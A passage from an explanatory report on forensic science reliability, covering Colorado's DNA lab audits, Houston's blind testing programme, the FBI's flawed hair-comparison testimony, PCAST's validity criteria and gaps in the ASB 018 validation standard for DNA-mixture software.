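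The Colorado Sun reports that 95 percent of the people surveyed and interviewed for the 2025 audit fully trusted the laboratories' results. Most of the interviewees were laboratory staff, and Woods's colleagues had trusted results that turned out to be false. Neither audit tested the bureau's review of her cases, so the estimate of about 1,000 affected cases is still the bureau's own. Forward Resolutions had no mandate to test the review, and the state auditors left it out to avoid interfering with the prosecution.

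Both audits deal with independence. Forward Resolutions advised separating forensic work from law enforcement by moving the laboratories out of the Colorado Bureau of Investigation and into their own division of the Department of Public Safety. State senator Mike Weissman welcomed the idea because it might bring the laboratories more attention and money. The separation would be fairly modest, since the laboratories and the state's investigators would still share a parent department. The firm also suggested trying an ombudsman, but the state decided to set up an oversight board through the Attorney General's Office. That puts the board outside the bureau but inside an office that defends convictions on appeal.

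Separating laboratories from the police can also make it harder for analysts and detectives to communicate. Five local laboratories in Colorado do DNA work, and some share a building with the police. Their staff told the Colorado Office of the State Auditor that they could quickly ask an investigator about a piece of evidence and teach detectives what to collect. Those conversations have to continue without a detective's theory of the case influencing the analyst.

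### What accreditation examines

Colorado's laboratories need accreditation to use the national DNA database and to ensure that courts admit their results. Assessors checking a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 read its written procedures, review training and equipment maintenance records, observe some of the work and examine a sample of case files. They also check that analysts have taken the required proficiency tests, though analysts nearly always know when they are being tested. DNA laboratories must also meet a separate FBI standard, with a review every year.

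An accreditation assessment can reveal an untrained analyst, a missing procedure or a badly maintained instrument. It is much less likely to reveal an analyst who knows the procedures and falsifies records to show they were followed, because assessors do not normally retest the evidence behind the files they read, and their sample of files may contain none of the false ones. Accreditation also does not produce an error rate for casework. When a laboratory finds an error, the standard requires it to notify the customer where necessary, and a crime laboratory's customer is usually the police. A defendant may need a separate law, like the one Colorado passed in 2025, to be sure of being told.

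Accreditation spread quickly in the United States while blind testing declined. The table uses the national censuses by Durose and colleagues and by Brooks.

| Share of US public crime laboratories | 2002 | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited | 70% | 82% | 88% | about 90% |
| Using blind tests | 27% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The share of laboratories that had someone reanalyse randomly chosen finished cases also fell, from 54 percent in 2002 to 35 percent in 2014. Fewer laboratories were therefore using the two checks best able to show whether ordinary casework was right, even as more were proving that they had a quality system.

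Accrediting bodies sometimes act firmly, though often after someone else has found the problem. The city laboratory in Washington, D.C., already belonged to an agency independent of the police when prosecutors brought in outside experts to re-examine cartridge cases from two 2015 homicides. The experts rejected the laboratory's conclusion that the same gun had fired them. Prosecutors also accused the laboratory's managers of concealing conflicting findings by their own examiners. The accrediting body suspended the laboratory in April 2021 and withdrew its accreditation the following month.

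### Houston's police laboratory and its replacement

Houston's police laboratory was not accredited when its problems became public in 2002. After a local television investigation, outside auditors found poorly trained DNA analysts, poor records and a leaking roof, and the police stopped DNA testing that December. Josiah Sutton, whom a jury had convicted of rape partly on the laboratory's evidence, left prison in 2003 after a new DNA test excluded him. An independent investigation led by Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, later reviewed about 3,500 cases from several sections of the laboratory.

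George Rodriguez spent 17 years in prison after a trial in which laboratory staff gave mistaken evidence about body fluids and hair. DNA testing later cleared him. A jury awarded him $5 million, but he settled with the city for $3.1 million. He also received about $1 million from the state.

Houston's police laboratory became accredited and resumed DNA work in 2006. In January 2008 the police suspended that work again, after an internal inquiry concluded that the head of the DNA section had improperly helped staff with a proficiency test. The staff knew it was a test, so help could be given specifically to improve the score.

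Houston set up a public corporation in 2012 to run its forensic work, with a board that the mayor appoints and the city council confirms. The corporation, now called the Houston Forensic Science Center, took over the laboratory in April 2014. It reports to its board rather than to the police chief, although the city still pays for most of its work and the police still send most of the evidence. It publishes its procedures and many of its quality records, which gives defence lawyers material that police laboratories often do not release.

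### Blind testing in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015. Its quality staff prepare evidence with a known answer, such as a blood sample containing a measured amount of alcohol. They package it like police evidence, invent the case details and send it through the normal intake process. The analyst receives it along with real cases. The test can therefore reveal mistakes in storage, instrument measurements, the analyst's judgement or the final report. A declared test usually comes from an outside supplier and checks much less of the process.

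Analysts have seldom recognised the disguised samples as tests. In a 2020 account of the programme, the Center's staff reported that they had submitted 973 blind samples by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The programme by then covered drugs, toxicology, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence.

Over about two and a half years, fingerprint examiners received 376 prints in 144 disguised cases. They never attributed a print to the wrong person, but they made other mistakes. When the true source was in the fingerprint database, only about 42 percent of searches listed that person as a candidate. The search software and the quality of the prints explain much of this shortfall, but the police would still have missed those suspects. A declared test that only gives an examiner two prints to compare would not have revealed this shortfall.

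Peter Stout, the Center's chief executive during much of this work, estimated that blind tests in about 5 percent of cases cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year. He said the tests let him state with 95 percent confidence that the laboratory's error rate was below 0.2 percent, and that he was aiming for one error in 5,000 cases.

Figures like these take many tests to support. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come back correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95 percent confidence, a laboratory must bring that chance down to 5 percent, which for small p takes about 3/p tests without an error. A limit of 0.2 percent requires about 1,500 tests. A limit of one in 5,000 requires about 15,000, or some fifty years of testing at the pace of the programme's first three years. A single figure for the whole laboratory can also hide a weak section, because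 hundreds of correct blood alcohol results don't show whether the fingerprint work is accurate.

Blind tests also take examiners' time away from real cases. The examiner in the queue model described earlier can complete 100 requests a month and receives 90. Adding blind tests equal to 5 percent of that caseload would raise the average time a request spends in the laboratory from three days to about five and a half. If 98 real requests arrived each month, the tests would push the total above 100 and the queue would grow indefinitely. Federal grants have mostly paid for reducing backlogs and buying new technology, so a laboratory that wants blind tests usually has to pay for the staff time from its own budget.

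### Do independence and blind testing explain the improvement?

Houston's forensic work is clearly better than it was in 2002, but nobody can say by how much. The police laboratory ran no comparable blind programme, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with the new one. Much had also changed before the Center took over. The laboratory had new staff and accreditation, and the city was already paying private companies to test about 6,600 old sexual assault kits. The city finished clearing that backlog in early 2015 through this extra capacity, before the blind tests began.

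The case for independence is the weaker of the two. Washington's laboratory was independent of the police and still lost its accreditation, while in Colorado an analyst in a police-run laboratory caught Woods deleting data in 2018. The managers in Colorado failed to respond properly. They answered to the head of an investigative agency and had reason to value an analyst who finished so many cases. An independent board might have asked harder questions, or it might have accepted the same assurances. Independence does make it easier for a director to spend money on finding the laboratory's mistakes and then publish them. But a police laboratory can also run blind tests if someone other than the analysts receives the evidence.

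The case for blind testing is stronger because it produces evidence about ordinary work, and Woods's record gives some idea of what it might have caught. About 9 percent of her cases were affected. If blind samples had been as likely as her real cases to prompt her to alter data, 31 of them would have given a 95 percent chance of at least one altered result. At 5 percent of her caseload, she would have received about 19 blind samples a year and reached 31 in roughly 20 months of her 29 years at the bureau.

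That estimate is optimistic. Many of Woods's deletions involved very small amounts of male DNA, so the quality staff would have needed to include such samples. They would also have noticed a false report of "no male DNA" much more easily than a skipped repeat test that left the final answer unchanged. To catch a skipped test, they would have had to compare her files with the instrument's data, as the reviewer did in 2018. Colorado could have made that comparison routine without a new laboratory or disguised samples. Even so, the $11 million that the response to Woods may cost would pay for a blind testing programme of Houston's size for at least 11 years.

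## The FBI's hair comparisons and the validity of forensic methods

Woods falsified the results of a DNA method that works well when analysts follow it. But nobody knew how often microscopic hair comparison gave wrong results, even when examiners were careful. FBI examiners still testified about hair comparisons for decades and taught the method to hundreds of people in state and local laboratories. In 2015 the FBI announced that its examiners had made scientifically unsupported statements in 257 of 268 trials in which their hair evidence had pointed to the defendant.

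### How examiners compared hairs

Examiners compared a hair from a crime scene with the suspect's hair under a comparison microscope, which shows two samples side by side. They looked at more than 20 features, such as the hair's outer scales, pigment and central core. Hairs from one head vary, so examiners typically asked for 25 to 50 of the suspect's hairs. If the features of the crime scene hair fell within the range of those hairs, the examiner reported that the suspect could be the source. A significant difference excluded the suspect, and slight differences could make the result inconclusive.

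Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that examiners could combine features from several of the suspect's hairs. A crime scene hair might therefore count as "consistent" with the suspect's sample even if no single hair in the sample had all the same features. The more varied the sample, the more easily a stranger's hair would be judged consistent with it.

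Even when an examiner correctly found that a hair was consistent with a person's sample, the jury could conclude little from it. Nobody had measured how common each combination of features was, so the number of other people who could have left the hair might have been ten or ten million.

Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* describes an 1882 American case in which an expert testified that hair from a suspect's wheelbarrow matched the victim's. The appeal court reversed the decision and called such evidence "of a most dangerous character". Hair comparison nevertheless became common in the 1970s, and the FBI spread it through short courses. The National Institute of Justice describes a one-week course that supplemented training in the examiners' own laboratories, while the FBI's 2015 announcement describes two-week courses taken by several hundred examiners over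 25 years.

By 1985 senior FBI staff accepted that hair comparison could not identify a specific person. At a symposium the FBI hosted that year, the forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained about experts who wrote that two hairs could share an origin, then added in court that they had examined thousands of hairs and never found two from different people that looked alike. The FBI adopted no formal guidance on testimony after the symposium, and its examiners went on making such claims.

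### The review of FBI testimony

In 2012, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases after courts had cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. The review included two outside groups, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The four organisations first agreed on what the science could support.

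The reviewers counted a statement as an error if an examiner said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. They also counted it as an error if an examiner attached a probability to a match, or called it rare in a way that suggested valid statistics. A third type of error was citing the number of hairs the examiner had compared in their career as evidence that the match was right.

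According to Cole and colleagues' reconstruction, the FBI began with about 21,700 cases involving hair comparison. It narrowed these to about 3,000 cases from before 2000 in which the hair evidence was important and incriminating, the court had convicted the defendant, and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed around 500 of them, including 268 with incriminating trial testimony. It found errors in 257 of those 268 cases, or 96 percent.

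At least 35 of the 268 defendants had received death sentences, and NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports errors in 33 of those cases. States had executed nine of these defendants by the time of the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners overstated their evidence, while NACDL gives 26 of 27. Cole and colleagues also refer to about 28 examiners, so 28 is probably right.

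By 2018 the FBI had found errors in 450 of 484 trial transcripts, or 93 percent, but in only half of 1,729 written laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. But testimony is also longer than a report, which gives an examiner more chances to make errors, and many of the reports may come from cases that ended in guilty pleas. The FBI has not published the transcripts, the names of the cases or a count of each type of error, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

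### Exaggerated testimony and wrong results

The 96 percent figure is the share of trials with exaggerated testimony, not the share of hairs matched to the wrong person. An examiner could overstate a correct match or describe a false one in careful language. At Kevin Richardson's trial for the 1989 assault on a jogger in New York's Central Park, an expert said that hairs on Richardson's clothes "could have" come from the victim. The FBI's reviewers would have accepted that wording. The prosecutor then told the jury that the hairs "matched", and years later the head of an FBI unit said the hairs had been unsuitable for comparison.

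The best direct evidence on wrong results comes from a 2002 FBI study, which used DNA to recheck hairs from earlier cases. Examiners had associated 80 of the hairs with particular people, and the DNA excluded the person in nine of those cases, or 11 percent. The study used mitochondrial DNA, which maternal relatives share, so it did not prove that the other 71 associations were right.

In a 2016 defence of hair comparison, the US Department of Justice denied that 11 percent was an error rate, noting that examiners had excluded many other hairs without sending them for DNA testing. The objection is fair if the figure is used as a false positive rate, which is the share of samples from different sources that examiners wrongly associate. Nine false associations would mean a rate of 10 percent if the examiners had compared 90 hairs that came from someone else, but only 1 percent if they had compared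 900.

The missing comparisons also make the 71 other associations less reassuring. Police usually have some reason to suspect the person whose hair they submit. If 85 percent of the hairs came from the suspect, an examiner who declared a match every time, without using the microscope, would be right 85 percent of the time.

The department also argued that associating a hair with the wrong person is not necessarily an error, because the examiner reports only that the person could be the source. That may excuse the examiner, but a juror deciding how much weight to give the association still needs to know how often it would occur with an innocent person's hair.

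Hair comparison is therefore a weak method whose accuracy has been poorly measured, though it is not necessarily worthless. A clear difference can exclude a suspect, and an examiner can tell human hair from animal hair, although even this can go wrong. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI examiner linked him to one of 13 hairs from a stocking mask. DNA testing later showed that none of the hairs was his and that one came from a dog.

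More careful wording would not have prevented many of the wrongful convictions. Cole and colleagues identified at least 129 people wrongly convicted partly on hair evidence and studied 125 of them, who had served an average of more than 15 years. State and local examiners testified in most of the cases. In 61 percent of their cases, they stayed within the FBI review's limits, using phrases such as "consistent with", so juries convicted innocent people after hearing testimony that the FBI would have called appropriate. The sample cannot show how state examiners usually testified, because it contains only known wrongful convictions and lacks complete transcripts for most of them.

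### What makes a method valid

Congress had already commissioned a broad study of forensic science from the National Academy of Sciences, which published its report in 2009. The report found that prosecutors often introduced forensic evidence without meaningful validation or a known error rate. For hair comparison, it found no accepted statistics on how common particular features were and no uniform standard for how many features had to match.

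President Barack Obama later asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what else the government should do. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) set out two requirements. The first is foundational validity, which requires studies showing that an examiner gets the same result when repeating an analysis, that different examiners agree, and that the method's measured error rate is low enough for its intended use.

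The second requirement, validity as applied, concerns the particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, must have used it properly in the case, and must not claim more than the studies support. Woods's altered results failed this requirement even though her method had foundational validity. An accurate fingerprint comparison would also fail it if the examiner told the jury that mistakes were impossible.

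PCAST held that experience, accreditation and professional consensus cannot replace accuracy studies. Examiners can make the same mistake for 20 years, and they may all agree with one another. The table gives the council's findings, including its fuller 2017 conclusion on hair.

| Method | PCAST's finding |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid only for some software and within narrow limits |
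| Fingerprints | Valid, but with a substantial error rate |
| Firearms | Not yet established, with only one suitable study |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Hair | No studies that establish validity |
| Bitemarks | Far from valid, with poor prospects |

The council's criticism of the hair research shows why a large number of comparisons can be weak evidence. The Justice Department cited a 1974 study with 370,230 comparisons and only nine pairs that the examiner could not tell apart. But 370,230 is the number of pairs that 861 hairs can form. A single examiner scored the hairs for various features and then used the microscope only on pairs with fewer than four differences. The study also did not test pairs of hairs from the same person, so an examiner who called every pair different would have done better, with no false matches.

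### Black-box studies

DNA analysis of a simple sample follows fixed steps that researchers can check one by one. Comparing fingerprints or bullets depends much more on judgement, so researchers treat the examiner as a black box. They give many examiners samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count how often they answer correctly. The samples should resemble those in real cases, and some pairs must come from different sources.

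The FBI published a study of this kind on fingerprints in 2011, with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. According to PCAST, examiners made six false identifications in the 3,628 comparisons where the prints came from different people and the examiner reached a conclusion. That is a rate of one in 604, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 306.

A study by the Miami-Dade police laboratory found a much higher rate of one in 24, and the true rate could be as high as one in 18. Its researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 false identifications were clerical mistakes. Excluding them would lower the rate to about one in 137. But clerical mistakes also occur in real cases, where a false identification can harm a defendant whatever its cause.

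Both rates are far above what jurors expect. In an experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors thought examiners would wrongly match fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons, and hairs once in a million. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases.

Many early firearms studies gave examiners a set of bullets and guns and told them to match each bullet to a gun. In these closed-set studies, the right gun was always present, so an examiner could choose the closest one or work by elimination. In a real case, the police may have recovered the wrong gun. PCAST (2017) estimates, in an addendum to its report, that closed-set studies understated false positive and inconclusive rates more than a hundredfold.

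The Ames Laboratory, a government research centre in Iowa, ran the first firearms study that satisfied the council. It gave 218 examiners separate comparisons of cartridge cases, so the answer to one gave no hint about the others. From the results, reported in 2014, the council calculated a false positive rate of one in 66, possibly as high as one in 46. That figure depends on how one treats the comparisons that examiners declined to decide.

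### How inconclusive answers change an error rate

Examiners in the Ames study made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and answered "inconclusive" in the other 735. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are excluded, and 34.8% if they count as errors.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
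|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST leaves inconclusive results out of the error rate because prosecutors normally use conclusive findings against a defendant. It gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Counting all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1 percent, but every match a jury heard about would be false.

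Counting every inconclusive answer as an error is too harsh, since some cartridge cases carry too few marks for anyone to decide. Some inconclusive answers still harm innocent suspects, who lose an elimination that might have cleared them. If examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in studies than in casework, even the middle figure will be too low. Houston's disguised samples would help show whether they do.

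### What a perfect score proves

A study that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the true error rate. Reversing the calculation behind Houston's blind tests shows that, after a perfect score in n independent tests, this limit is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 100 tests without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. After 25 tests, it could be about 11 percent (the approximation, which is less exact for small samples, gives 12 percent). To support the mock jurors' belief that hair examiners err once in a million comparisons, researchers would need about three million independent tests without a mistake.

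The tests must be independent, and some apparently impressive results fail this requirement. The Department of Justice cited a 1983 study in which hair comparison correctly paired 100 hairs with 100 known samples. Even if those had been 100 independent tests, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. But the right source was always present, and each correct pairing could make the remaining ones easier, so the study cannot support even that limit.

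### Objections and replies

On the day the PCAST report came out, the Justice Department said the council had overlooked numerous suitable studies. The council asked for them and received written responses from 26 parties, citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December 2016, the department told the council it had no further studies to offer.

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to express "substantial concern" about the report's logic. Some practitioners had also warned that excluding bitemark evidence could make it harder to convict guilty people. That is a real harm if the evidence is accurate, but without error rates nobody can compare it with the harm of convicting innocent people.

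Other practitioners argued for other ways to establish validity. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when they have no good trials. PCAST replied that doctors act for a patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, while courts require experts to use reliable methods. A committee whose field includes hair conceded that the discipline's error rate was unknown, which was PCAST's objection, but denied that this made the discipline any less scientific.

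Firearms specialists defended studies that used sets of bullets, because examiners often begin a real case by sorting ammunition from the scene. The council answered that examiners tell juries the ammunition came from a particular gun, so studies should test that claim rather than how well examiners sort ammunition.

The fingerprint committee's better argument was that black-box studies would use up funds for research into why examiners make mistakes and how software could replace their judgement. The council partly agreed. It preferred to spend more on objective methods where studies had already established a method's accuracy, as with fingerprints. Hair and shoeprint examiners had no such studies, so they would have to do them or stop offering their testimony.

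In 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal, which argued, among other things, that an average error rate from a study does not apply to every laboratory and case. This is true, and a skilled examiner with a clear print should do better than average. But it does not justify telling a jury nothing about errors. A laboratory that believes it is better than average can test its own examiners and report the result.

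### What courts and laboratories have changed

PCAST left decisions about admissibility to judges. Most have continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence, but some have restricted what examiners may say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have testified, without any caveat, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. Examiners in Maryland may still say that the marks are consistent with that gun. That wording is more modest, but Cole and colleagues found the same kind in many of the hair cases that ended in exoneration.

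The federal rule on expert evidence also became stricter in December 2023. Lawyers who want to call an expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule does not require a measured error rate, so a lot still depends on the judge and on whether the defence can afford its own expert.

A second large study, by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, has since reported false positive rates below 1 percent for both bullets and cartridge cases. Firearms examiners can now cite more than one suitable study, as the council had demanded. But the researchers included inconclusive answers in the total, so their figures are not directly comparable with the council's one in 66.

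PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate forensic methods every year, because NIST does no casework and has no stake in the results. PCAST proposed $4 million for the task. NIST has since published reviews of several methods, though not every year, and concluded in 2023 that bitemark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation.

Laboratories still compare hairs under a microscope, mostly to choose which ones to send for DNA testing. North Carolina's state laboratory was still revising its *Technical Procedure for Microscopic Hair Analysis* (2025) in April 2025, to clarify when staff should ask the police for more hair samples from known people. Screening hairs this way can save laboratories the cost of testing every one. A DNA test can then correct a false association, unless the hair contains too little DNA or nobody pays for the test.

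States have been slow to look for past mistakes. The main accrediting body for crime laboratories encouraged them in 2013 to review old hair cases but did not require it. Cole and colleagues identified reviews in at most 17 states, none of which had published results by 2023.

### Why examiners went so long without an error rate

Hair examiners seldom learned whether they had been right. Before DNA testing, they had no check comparable to the operations and autopsies from which doctors sometimes learn that a diagnosis was wrong. A conviction seemed to confirm the match, but the match may have been one of the jury's reasons for convicting.

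Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit, Myron Scholberg and Alan Robillard, later said that nobody had properly trained them to tell jurors how often different people's hairs might appear to match. An FBI-commissioned analysis blamed weak leadership and overconfident laboratory managers.

The courts also gave laboratories little reason to measure how often their examiners were wrong. Once judges had admitted hair evidence, later judges could cite their decisions. A proper study would have taken examiners away from waiting cases and probably produced an error rate that defence lawyers could use against them. The lack of a study mainly harmed defendants rather than the laboratories.

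The government also treated earlier warnings as problems with individual examiners. In 1996, the Department of Justice created a task force to deal with unsupported analysis and overstated testimony from the FBI laboratory, and the task force concentrated on cases involving 13 examiners (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2014). The FBI's own DNA study in 2002 was a broader warning, but the FBI did not begin reviewing its hair testimony for another ten years.

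## The audit standard for DNA-mixture software

American crime laboratories have to test DNA-mixture software before they use it in criminal cases, a safeguard that hair comparison never had. ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020, specifies what those tests must cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found that a laboratory could meet the standard without establishing which samples the software can handle. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a similar weakness.

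### How the software weighs DNA evidence

A swab from a gun or a door handle may hold DNA from several people. At each place on the genome that laboratories examine, a person has two variants, one from each parent. A mixture combines everyone's variants. Some are too faint to detect, and copying the DNA for analysis adds false signals. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well different combinations of people would explain such data.

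The analyst gives the software the data from the crime scene sample, a reference profile from the suspect and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

LR = (probability of the data if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the data if a stranger contributed instead)

Suppose a mixture from a victim and one other person shows variants A, B and C at one location. The victim has A and B, so the other person must have C, either twice or together with A or B. The suspect has B and C, which explains the data, so the top of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if the suspect contributed, is 1. The bottom is the probability of the data if a stranger contributed instead. If each variant has a frequency of 0.1 in the population, a stranger has a 0.01 chance of having C twice, 0.02 of having A and C, and 0.02 of having B and C. These add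 up to 0.05, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Ten independent locations like this one would give a combined ratio of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

If the suspect were one of 1,000 people equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of 20 would raise the suspect's chance of being the source from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. A ratio of 20 therefore does not mean that the suspect is 95 percent likely to be the source.

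The ratio depends on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. Suppose the analyst estimates that the same mixture came from three people. If the suspect was one of them, the third person's two variants must each be A, B or C, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. If two strangers contributed instead, their four variants must each be A, B or C, with at least one C, which has a probability of 0.3⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 0.0065. The ratio falls from 20 to about 14. Over ten locations, it falls from 10 trillion to about 260 billion.

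Commercial programs also use the strength of each signal and allow for missing variants, so nobody can check their results on complex mixtures with arithmetic like this. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

### Internal validation and the operating range

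The developer tests the software first. Each laboratory then validates it internally on mixtures it has prepared from known people's DNA, because the laboratory's instruments and analysts also affect the results. This validation should establish an operating range, meaning the kinds of samples on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. The most important features of a sample are the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA and each contributor's share of it.

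Judges have used this range to keep results from juries. Jin and colleagues cite *U.S. v. Ortiz* (2024) and *U.S. v. Johnston* (2025), in which federal courts excluded likelihood ratios because the samples fell outside the limits of the laboratories' own validation studies. In *U.S. v. Lewis* (2020), a court admitted some results and excluded others on similar grounds. A defendant cannot make this argument if the laboratory that tested the sample never set such limits.

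Compliance with a standard can also help the prosecution. In *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023), the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. Few judges can assess a validation study themselves, so it matters what compliance proves.

### How the researchers tested the standard

ASB 018 is the 2020 *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), a professional society. The board's standards use "shall" for requirements that an auditor can check and "should" for recommendations.

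Jin and colleagues listed every "shall" requirement for internal validation and compared the list with five validation reports totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading most generous to the laboratory. The table gives some of the results.

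| Requirement in ASB 018 | What was enough on the generous reading |
|---|---|
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | It had some part in conducting or reviewing the study |
| Studies "shall address" precision | Some part of the report deals with variation between repeated runs |
| Studies "shall also consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Some part of the report looks at their effect on the software |
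| The laboratory "shall perform sufficient studies" of variability | A test of at least two samples that captures one source of variation |

All five reports could pass as compliant. The researchers then inferred the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found that the reports repeatedly fell short of those aims.

### What the five reports left out

The standard defines a probabilistic genotyping system as software, with or without hardware, which leaves out the analyst. Laboratories must "address" the software's accuracy and, under a separate requirement, "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors. They can therefore measure error rates using the correct number, then vary the number in a separate experiment to see whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. Neither experiment measures how often the result is wrong when an analyst has to estimate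 the number of contributors.

Palm Beach and Maryland used the correct number of contributors when they measured errors, but analysts can get that number wrong. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in several of these the software's results wrongly suggested that someone whose DNA was present had not contributed. The laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice and correct some faulty results, but it did not test whether its own analysts would.

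The Colorado laboratory that employed Missy Woods may not have run all of its own tests. Its report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 describes internal validation as gathering data "within the laboratory", but none of its requirements specifies who must run the software or estimate the number of contributors.

Laboratories also differed widely in how much they tested. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to measure sensitivity and specificity, the software's ability to recognise contributors and non-contributors, and New York used 40 in 2021. To measure how much the ratio varied between runs, Maryland used a single four-person sample and New York used eight samples. Palm Beach relied partly on its validation of an earlier version. The standard sets no minimum number of tests and does not require laboratories to justify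 the number they choose. By the calculation used for Houston's blind tests, even 17 independent tests without a mistake would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 16 percent.

The definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", but laboratories do not have to write any. Maryland reported that up to 1.3 percent of comparisons wrongly supported a non-contributor's presence and up to 16 percent wrongly pointed away from a contributor. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated beforehand what error rates it would accept. Without a stated limit, neither a defence lawyer who objects to the first figure nor a prosecutor who objects to the second can show that the software failed.

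Without a definition of failure, errors did not lead to restrictions. New York's earlier report called its false positives "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's advised caution after several false negatives, but none of the five used the errors to rule out a type of sample. Under ASB 018, validation should show the software's "limitations", but the standard does not define the word or require laboratories to list them. New York did treat ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. This removes weak results but does not stop a falsely high ratio from reaching a jury, which is a particular danger when a suspect shares many variants with the real contributor, as close relatives do.

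The reports also left out information that outsiders would need to check the conclusions. They described test mixtures as "varying" in their proportions or in how many variants people shared, often without giving the range. New York's earlier report plotted the ratios for non-contributors on a graph that showed several false positives, but it did not list the exact values. The standard uses "shall" for documenting studies but "it is incumbent upon" for making the results useful to third parties, and an auditor may not be able to enforce the second wording.

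### Limits of the study and the standards writers' replies

Five reports are a small sample. Because 91 American laboratories use STRmix, Jin and colleagues would expect roughly 100 such reports, but the public repository they searched held only these five. All five concern STRmix, and their similarities probably reflect a template from its developer and older guidelines that many laboratories follow. Three predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. A professional assessor might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did.

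Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them practical knowledge of validation studies but also a professional stake in the weaknesses they found. Their account of the standard's aims is also open to dispute, because they interpreted "limitations" using AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, which states that such factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard.

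The study did not measure how often STRmix gives wrong results in casework. It also did not examine the laboratories' casework procedures, which may contain limits missing from the validation reports. *Ortiz* and *Johnston* show that some laboratories do set usable limits. These objections do not undermine the study's main finding, which is about what the standard's wording allows. One poor report that meets every requirement would be enough to show a gap.

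The standards writers had heard the same criticism while drafting. In the first round of comments, someone warned that laboratories could meet the standard with wholly inadequate studies. The AAFS Standards Board replied that the comment gave no specifics and that the board could not act on it. Other commenters proposed specific requirements, such as tests with one or two contributors too many or tests of mixtures from relatives. The board answered that more detailed requirements would be too prescriptive.

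The board had a better reason for refusing to set a minimum number of samples. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures and decide not to interpret them, while one that plans to interpret them needs to test many more. A fixed number could be wasteful for one laboratory and too low for another. But the board could have required each laboratory to justify its own number.

In a second round, in 2018 and 2019, the board changed "should" to "shall" in the sentence on wrong estimates of the number of contributors, which made the duty mandatory. But it kept the verb "consider", so an auditor still had little to check. The board also refused to make the standard retroactive, so it did not require laboratories already using the software to update their old studies.

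Some laboratories did have to make changes to comply. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that state laboratories adopted most of ASB 018 in October 2023 but took until May 2025 to implement the provisions on documentation and internal approval of compliance. This suggests the standard can improve record-keeping, even if it leaves the tests largely unchanged.

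### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

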